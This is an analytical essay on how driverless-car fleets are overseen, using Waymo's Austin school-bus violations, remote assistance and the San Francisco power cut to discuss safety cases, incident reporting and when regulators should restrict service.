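At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo's school-bus recall, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

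The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

Nobody has publicly explained why the agent said no. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the findings, because the NTSB has not determined a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo has been testing stop-arm lighting with the school district, so the lights may have been hard to read on video. The passing cars may also have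 made it look as if the bus wasn't loading.

The car had already made the correct decision when it requested assistance. The agent's response to that request was a wrong override, in the terms of the override inequality.

The wording of the question made a mistake easier because it asked both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could refer to either. A more specific question, such as whether a stop arm was out, would have directed the agent to the evidence that mattered. An answer could also save the car little time, since a school bus seldom stays at a stop for more than a minute or two.

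In this kind of exchange, asking even very accurate agents can be more dangerous than always waiting. Suppose Waymo's cars stop 1,000 times for what might be a bus with active signals, and the signals are active 900 times. Cars that always waited would wait needlessly 100 times and never pass a bus illegally. If the cars ask agents who are right 99% of the time, they will wait needlessly once and pass illegally nine times. Asking cuts total errors from 100 to 10, but nine of those 10 are illegal passes that put children at risk.

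If a car could move only after two agents had independently answered "No", the expected number of illegal passes would fall from nine to about 0.1, with one more needless wait. The real improvement would be smaller because both agents would see the same scene, as two test drivers in one car do.

The NTSB's account describes no second check of this kind. The companies say their software would reject unsafe advice, but Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The software may well be good at rejecting a path that would lead to a collision, as in Waymo's example of the cyclist. But the road past the bus was apparently clear, and the danger was that a child might step into it. A car that asks whether a bus's signals are active is also poorly placed to check the answer, because it would need the same information it is asking for.

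### What companies told the Senate

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of the company's remote assistance agents worked overseas. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, describes acquaintances who reacted as though Waymo had been caught doing something wrong. Waymo had publicly explained remote assistance almost two years earlier, but had not said where the agents were.

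The companies' letters and later replies to Markey's staff give the following picture.

| Company | Where agents work | One-way delay, milliseconds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not given |
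| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | Not given |

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of its agents are in the Philippines and need a local driving licence instead of an American one. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

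Markey's office considers both the overseas staffing and the longer delay unsafe. It does matter whether agents know American road rules, and Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local rules. But the agent in the Austin incident, the best-documented mistake, was in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States would not have prevented it. An extra tenth of a second also makes little difference when the car is stopped and the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply.

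The time an agent takes to answer matters more than the network delay. Markey asked Waymo for both the average and the worst-case answer time, but Waymo gave only an average, "a matter of seconds".

Training also varies. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Waymo tests agents separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certificates immediately after a mistake. It measures correctness and handling time, and being timed could encourage agents to answer before they are sure. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme against an industry standard and spent several days at one of its centres. By Waymo's account, the audit covered procedures and training, which is useful but doesn't show how often agents answer wrongly.

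None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars ask for help. Waymo said the number of requests was "not material" to understanding its software, since the cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. That is a reasonable objection to a raw count, but it doesn't apply to another figure Markey requested, the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, as confidential.

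May Mobility argued that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. The concern is reasonable because a developer that set its cars to request help more readily would look worse, much as a cautious test driver does in California's disengagement reports. That is a reason to define the measure carefully, but a regulator could still collect it in confidence.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo declined to give details in its letter of 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident. The NTSB published the agent's answer two weeks after that letter. Markey released his findings on 31 March and announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation on agents' qualifications, location and delay (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

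### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waited in the road.

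SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* refers only to hundreds. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. The surge also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders.

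Waymo's four assistance centres can take over from one another if one goes down, but this helps little when demand rises everywhere at once. The cars ran the same software and met the same problem, so many of them requested help at the same time. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. That order is hard to arrange if remote assistants handle each car separately.

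Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he said regulators should require proof that companies can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage phone networks as well as traffic lights and leave cars unable to reach an agent.

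### How many agents a surge requires

The average number of agents busy at any moment is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes:

agents needed = requests per minute × minutes per request.

Since no company publishes its request rate, the figures below are invented, apart from the 70 agents that Waymo reported in February 2026. At the ordinary rate of 30 requests a minute, Waymo's fleet at that time would have made one request for about every 13 miles it drove. In the surge, three times as many requests arrive, and each takes four times as long because the agent has to make sense of a crowded junction.

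| | Ordinary day | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute that need an answer | 30 | 90 |
| Minutes per request | 0.5 | 2 |
| Agents needed | 15 | 180 |
| Requests that 70 agents can answer per minute | 140 | 35 |
| Growth in the backlog per minute | None | 55 |

The two increases multiply, so the company needs 12 times as many agents. After ten minutes, 550 requests are waiting, and the agents need almost 16 minutes to clear them even if no more arrive. The backlog eventually stops growing because cars waiting for an answer send few new requests, but by then much of the fleet is standing still. The stopped cars may block others, which then need help too.

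Even on an ordinary day, 15 agents would be too few, because a queue would form whenever several requests arrived at once. Seventy agents would be plenty if all of them could take any request, but some are certified only for certain tasks, and others may be dealing with a collision.

Keeping 180 agents on duty for a rare surge would leave most of them idle on a normal day. It is cheaper to reduce requests or take cars off the road early. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo suspended service during the power cut, but only after cars had stalled across San Francisco. At a hearing in March, it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

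Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Fewer requests shorten the queues, but people also check fewer of the cars' decisions to cross. How much risk this adds at dark junctions depends on how often agents stopped a car from making a mistake instead of just confirming the software's decision, and Waymo has not published that figure.

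A new California law, described in IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), lets local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The law also requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028.

### The case for assistance on request

The companies argue that remote assistance helps with unusual scenes without adding moment-to-moment risk, because the car never depends on a quick answer. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if no agent replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars brake and swerve without remote help, and can find a place to stop if they lose the connection.

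This is a good argument about collisions that happen within a second or two, like the one in Santa Monica. It also fits the earlier calculation, in which a person did more good by seeing only flagged situations than by watching every decision. Agents can also improve the software, because Motional uses the plans they have reviewed as training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This drop suggests that the software learned to handle one common difficulty, but it doesn't show whether Motional's cars request help less often overall.

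The argument is weaker when it assumes that stopping is always safe. A stationary car can delay an ambulance, even if it may be unlikely to hit anyone. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet.

Assistance on request also depends on the software detecting that it needs help. When Waymo's software failed to identify a freeway construction zone, there was no obvious trigger for a request about one. However good the agents are, they learn of such a mistake only if something or someone else alerts them.

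### How often agents prevent harm

The known cases are a poor guide to how useful agents are, because only failures attract attention. If an agent correctly tells a car that a lane is closed, the car goes another way and nobody files a report. The Austin mistake came to light in a district whose buses carry cameras to record passing vehicles.

A single documented error does not show how reliable remote agents are. At a hypothetical rate of 30 answers a minute, agents would answer about 43,000 requests a day. If they got 1 in 10,000 wrong, they would still make about four mistakes a day, most of them probably harmless. To estimate the real error rate, an outsider would need to know the total number of answers and check a random sample of them against the video.

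Even that would not show how much harm the agents prevent, because it leaves out what the car would have done on its own. A correct answer may have averted a collision or saved a passenger two minutes. Waymo logs every exchange, so it could study this with simulations like those it ran for its test drivers in Phoenix.

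## What a sound oversight arrangement contains

When a remote agent gives a car a wrong answer, someone else has to notice, find out whether other agents make the same mistake, and keep the cars away from similar situations until the answers improve. Standards and laws now assign parts of this work, mostly crash reporting. They provide much less guidance on who may restrict a service before anyone is hurt, or how to tell whether a fix has worked.

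### What overseers need

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To monitor a system well, overseers must have the right information, notice the part that matters and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must also be able and willing to act, and a suitable action must be available in time.

In the autumn of 2025, no organisation involved with Waymo and Austin's school buses met all five conditions. The school district had video of the violations and understood what it showed, but could not control the cars. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road at certain hours, but disagreed about the risk. The regulator, NHTSA, had legal powers, but got its information largely from the news media, the district and Waymo.

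Gaube and colleagues also applied their framework to an automated hiring system. They found that two people with the same oversight duty might each leave the job to the other. Each decision to stop a service should therefore belong to one named person or office.

### A safety case for a stop-sign detector

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car responds safely to stop signs", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It also states the conditions and assumptions under which the claims hold. A safety case is harder to make for a learned model than for ordinary software, because training examples replace a detailed specification.

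AMLAS, a method from the University of York, deals with this in six stages that run alongside development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a camera-based detector for stop signs.

| Stage | What the developer must show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the car's safety requirements fall on this component | Detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a false one in under 1% of frames; place signs within 1.2 metres |
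| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets for the model capture those needs | Score at least 0.90 for detection and placement, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Remove German signs from images meant for British roads; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and training method is sound | Log each decision; choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false signs |
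| 5. Verification | That the model meets its targets on data kept from its developers | Test difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog |
| 6. Deployment | That the car still meets its requirements with the model installed | Test the detector as part of the whole vehicle |

Numerical requirements are easier to check, but a system can meet them and still be unsafe. If the developer averages the 95% over all signs, a detector could pass by detecting 19 signs in every frame while always missing the twentieth because a branch hides part of it. At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera that takes ten frames a second has about 60 chances to detect each sign. Three scattered misses would do no harm, but 60 in a row could send the car through the junction. The developer should therefore apply the 95% to each sign separately. An auditor could spot the problem with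 averaging just by reading the requirement.

A safety case for one component also depends on the analysis of the whole vehicle having given that component the right requirements, an assumption Paterson and colleagues state openly. A flawless safety case for a school-bus detector would not have covered the fault in how Waymo's software ranked two rules.

AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment. A network trained to drive by reinforcement learning would need further arguments about its reward and its simulator.

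### Testing the case in service

A developer writes most of a safety case before the cars have met many of the situations it covers. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, therefore calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and it tests a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

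If a developer claims that its car stays stopped for school buses, the indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters. Unlike this indicator, a general performance figure such as miles per disengagement can rise or fall without contradicting anything the developer has said. Once an indicator passes its limit, the developer has to change the car, restrict its use or withdraw the claim.

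In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for Britain's transport department, Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar duty. A manufacturer would state in its safety case what it intended to monitor, and would tell the regulator immediately if an event invalidated the case. They also examined 165 rules of the Highway Code to work out what information someone would need to check whether a vehicle had obeyed them. The scheme was for shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph, but they intended it to extend to other vehicles.

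### What companies must report

The main standing federal duty in the United States is to report crashes, under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, deploys an airbag, involves a tow truck or strikes a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report many less serious crashes monthly, generally those that cause more than $1,000 of damage or in which its own car struck something. An unverified complaint or news story is enough to start the reporting period.

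The order covers a crash that an automated car helped to cause, even if nothing touched the car, but only if there was a physical impact somewhere. An automated car that illegally passes a school bus and hits nothing appears to fall outside the order.

In May 2026 NHTSA considered requests to expand the order and left it unchanged. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) says that requiring reports of near misses would add to companies' work, and that requiring fleet mileage would change the purpose of a system meant to give early warning. NHTSA can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

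The argument about workload is much stronger for near misses than for mileage. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report automated-driving crashes each year and assumes each report takes two hours. If each company also spent two hours a month reporting its mileage, that would add 67 × 12 × 2 = 1,608 hours a year, about 8% of the 19,208 hours the order already requires. Outsiders could then use the mileage to calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

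Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the 2025 changes to the crash-reporting order for doing little about underreporting. NHTSA has since declined to require independent verification, which it says would delay reports. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to replace it with a permanent rule. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, the agency has also withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme in which independent assessors would have reviewed companies' safety cases.

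California requires much more. Rules adopted in April, which are taking effect in phases, require a safety case and reports of mileage, hard braking, system failures and stalled vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state can therefore have a record of a driverless car illegally passing a school bus even if nobody is hurt.

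The California rules also require 50,000 test miles in each of two phases, first with a supervising driver and then without one, before a company can apply to deploy cars. This testing will expose obvious faults but reveal little about crash rates, so the safety case has to supply most of the assurance. At the human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, a driver would average about 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles and would have none 83% of the time.

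Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would make it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information. It would also let the government order corrections, impose fines and suspend a vehicle's authorisation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so most of these powers are still untested in practice.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report critical events to the authority that approved them. UN negotiators aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026, which would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reporting on cars in service. The United States does not use this approval system.

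Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply directly to cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law. For those cars, the Act only obliges the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 14 would also need adapting for driving. It requires designers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine, but research on supervising drivers suggests that this awareness does little to keep them alert.

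### The request from Austin's schools

On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reported 1.5 illegal passes of school buses a week. It said that five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates. The district wanted the pause to last until Waymo could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law, which no driver, human or automated, could do.

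The letter set no geographical limit, although Shepardson (2025) describes the request as applying around schools. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply but did not order it to. Waymo refused. The district's police chief said, "They did not agree with our risk assessment," according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools made a similar request and that Austin later repeated its own.

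A rough calculation partly supports Waymo's refusal. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's driverless miles, and the whole fleet was covering about two million miles a week. If a third of the Austin driving took place during the hours in the letter, a ten-week pause would have removed about 500,000 miles. Human drivers covering that distance would have about 1.9 injury crashes at the benchmark rate, compared with 0.3 for Waymo. The pause would also have prevented about 15 illegal passes, so it would have reduced injuries only if more than one pass in ten injured a child.

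This probably makes the pause look worse than it was. Many injury crashes are minor, while a car that hits a child may kill them. If hitting a child is as bad as 20 ordinary injury crashes, the break-even point falls to one pass in 200. People also drive better on a weekday morning than late at night, and some passengers would have taken a bus or not travelled.

Waymo also had options other than a citywide pause or no change. Koopman points out that it could have put supervising drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking data to keep away from school buses. If avoiding the buses removed only a twentieth of the miles that a pause would, it would cause about a twentieth as many extra crashes. A supervising driver would have had an unusually easy task, because a school bus is large, brightly lit and visible well in advance, and the driver would only need to keep the car stopped.

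Waymo was poorly placed to make this decision alone. It had the best data, but a pause would have cost it revenue, and outsiders could not check its risk assessment. The district was also biased, because people would blame it for an injured child but not for an extra crash elsewhere. A state regulator could weigh both risks if it had Waymo's data and could act within days.

No such regulator was active in Texas that November. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* bars local authorities from regulating driverless cars, so the decision belongs to the state. The law took effect in September 2025 but did not require state agencies to start enforcing it then, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The state's motor vehicle department had begun enforcement by June 2026, when it opened a public complaint process, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated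 Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

Even now, the department can restrict a fleet on safety grounds only if its driving has caused serious injury or is likely to. It must give the company a reasonable period to correct the problem, and the company then certifies that it has done so and explains how. The law does not require the department to test the correction. A letter like Waymo's of 5 November might have largely met the certification requirement, even though violations continued after it.

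California's rules are better suited to a dispute like Austin's. The DMV can limit a fleet's size and speed, and where and in what weather it drives, without withdrawing its permit. It used its permit powers to keep Waymo off freeways in November. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

### Who watches, who acts and how fast

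The table sets out a possible arrangement, based on the failures in Austin, Tempe, San Francisco and elsewhere. The triggers and deadlines are suggestions, and no current law contains them all.

| What is watched | Who watches | What triggers action | Who may restrict or stop service | How fast | How to verify a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software | Reviewers outside the team that built it | A safety-case claim fails a test, or an old fault returns | The developer's head of safety | Before release | Repeat the tests with the runtime monitor installed |
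| Violations near children, road workers or emergency crews | The developer; schools, police and road crews | More violations per 1,000 encounters than a preset limit | The developer; the state regulator if the developer declines | One day for the developer, three for the regulator | Count violations and encounters over a period set in advance |
| Crashes | The developer and NHTSA | A serious injury the car may have caused, or too many crashes for one release | The developer; the state regulator | Hours | Replay the crash in simulation, then track the crash rate |
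| Remote assistance | The operations manager; an auditor who samples answers | An answer that leads a car to break the law, or long waits | The operations manager | Minutes | Retest agents on similar scenes; rehearse a surge |
| Supervising drivers | A camera in the car and a reviewer | Long or repeated glances away from the road | The shift supervisor | At once | Review a random sample of recordings |
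| The developer's monitoring | An outside auditor | An outsider reports a violation that the developer missed | The state regulator | Weeks | Search old logs again; check that the monitoring flags known cases |

A sound arrangement should set its triggers in advance, because after an incident a company can always argue that the latest case was unusual or that a fix is nearly ready, and both may be true. Under a preset limit, the company must restrict the service first and argue afterwards. However, a company that must stop after a certain number of violations has a reason not to find them, which the auditor's search of old logs is meant to counter.

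The developer should be free to restrict its own service at any time without permission. It should need the regulator's agreement only to resume service after the regulator has stepped in.

### Checking that a fix has worked

Suppose Waymo had told Austin's schools that a software update would reduce illegal passes to two in ten weeks. At the district's rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been 15 without the update. Suppose six then occur. If violations are independent and the true average is two, the chance of exactly *k* violations is

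P(*k*) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!

Adding the values for *k* from 0 to 5 gives 0.983, so six or more would occur by chance only 1.7% of the time. The update has probably not done what the company promised, even though violations have fallen by 60%.

A regulator could therefore set the limit at six violations before the ten weeks begin and act as soon as the sixth occurred. A fix that worked as promised would still reach the limit only 1.7% of the time, and a fix that did nothing would almost certainly reach it. One that only halved the violations would reach it about 76% of the time, so the test would miss roughly a quarter of such fixes.

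The limit also has to reflect how often the cars meet buses. If the fleet doubled in size during the ten weeks, a fix that worked as promised would leave four violations on average, and there would be six or more 21% of the time. This is another reason for companies to count encounters as well as violations. Violations can also cluster, for example at one badly lit stop, which makes a high count more likely by chance than the formula suggests.

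A period without violations is also easy to misread. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two clean weeks would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so they would be good evidence that the fix had some effect. It would take 15 clean weeks to show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen below two violations in ten weeks.

The update probably helped in Austin, but cars were still passing buses, in one case after the remote agent gave a wrong answer. The district had recorded 19 violations by 20 November and 23 by late January, according to Education Week. Allowing for holidays, those four additional violations came in about six school weeks, when the old rate would have produced nine. If the rate had not changed, the chance of four or fewer would have been about 5%.

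### The case for lighter oversight

If driverless cars crash less than people do, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if the United States allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because they assumed that cars on the road would keep improving.

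Waymo's cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than the company's human benchmark, so at two million miles a week they prevent about six a week. If a regulator made Waymo wait four weeks to double its fleet, and people drove the extra miles instead, there would be about 25 more injury crashes. A regulator who delays an expansion should be able to name a risk at least as large as the harm the delay would cause.

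Delaying a software release does far less harm than keeping the cars off the road, because they keep driving with the old version. Suppose a new release would reduce Waymo's injury crashes by 5%. At two million miles a week, a four-week delay would lead to about 0.3 extra injury crashes across the fleet. The harm from delay is therefore a strong argument against slow permits and broad suspensions, but a weak one against careful review of each release.

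The harm from keeping automated vehicles off the road can also depend on which human driver the law uses for comparison. Under Britain's Act, automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, who are safer than the average driver. A fleet 20% safer than the average driver might fail that standard, even though replacing average drivers with it would reduce injuries. Perren and colleagues note that when Britain's Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards, none won majority support.

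Another objection is that regulators may respond to the incidents that reach the news, regardless of how often they happen. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district now has a little over 7,000 illegal passes, apparently per year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo would account for about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of the total. Almost all the danger to children at Austin's bus stops comes from human drivers, few of whom make national news.

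But Waymo's cars are also a tiny share of Austin's traffic. If they make up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that meet stopped buses, they were passing illegally at a higher rate than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse, which would fit a share of about 0.08%. Waymo says its cars do better than people. Counting encounters with stopped buses would help to settle this, so it is a better response to publicised incidents than ignoring them or suspending the fleet.

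Koopman also suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, who would probably lose their licences after dozens of such violations. Applying one driver's limit to the whole fleet would be too strict, because Waymo's Austin cars together drive about as far as 600 typical Americans. Points would have to be counted per encounter or per mile.

Different rules in each state also add to companies' costs, and NHTSA says it wants national requirements to replace what it calls "an onerous patchwork". A single set of forms would be easier for companies to complete and would make their reports easier for researchers to compare. But the federal order currently collects neither mileage nor traffic violations, so replacing California's reports with it would remove the figures needed to judge how common a fault is.
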